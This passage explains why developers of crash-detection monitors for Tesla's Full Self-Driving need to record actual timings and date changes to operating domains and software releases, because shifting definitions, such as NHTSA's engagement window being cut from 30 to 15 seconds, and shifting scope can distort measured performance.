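Label corrections should cover crash records as well as images. The definitions used in those records can also change. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) counted a crash if FSD had been engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The 2026 letter shortens this to 15 seconds, so a crash in which the driver switched FSD off 20 seconds earlier no longer counts. A developer who stores the actual times can recount the crashes under either definition, but one who stores only a yes or no has to go back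 to the recordings, if they still exist.

Developers need to date changes to the ODD because these changes can make a monitor look better without improving it. If a company takes its vehicles off freeways, it will have no more incidents in freeway work zones, but its software may be no better at recognising them. Software releases cause the same problem. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the notes for a version that Tesla began releasing to early testers in November. The notes list a new vision encoder, different speeds in bad weather, and less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles. Any of these could change the number of crashes in fog. If a monitor used the encoder's features, the developer would also have to refit the monitor before comparing its alarms with those of the previous version.
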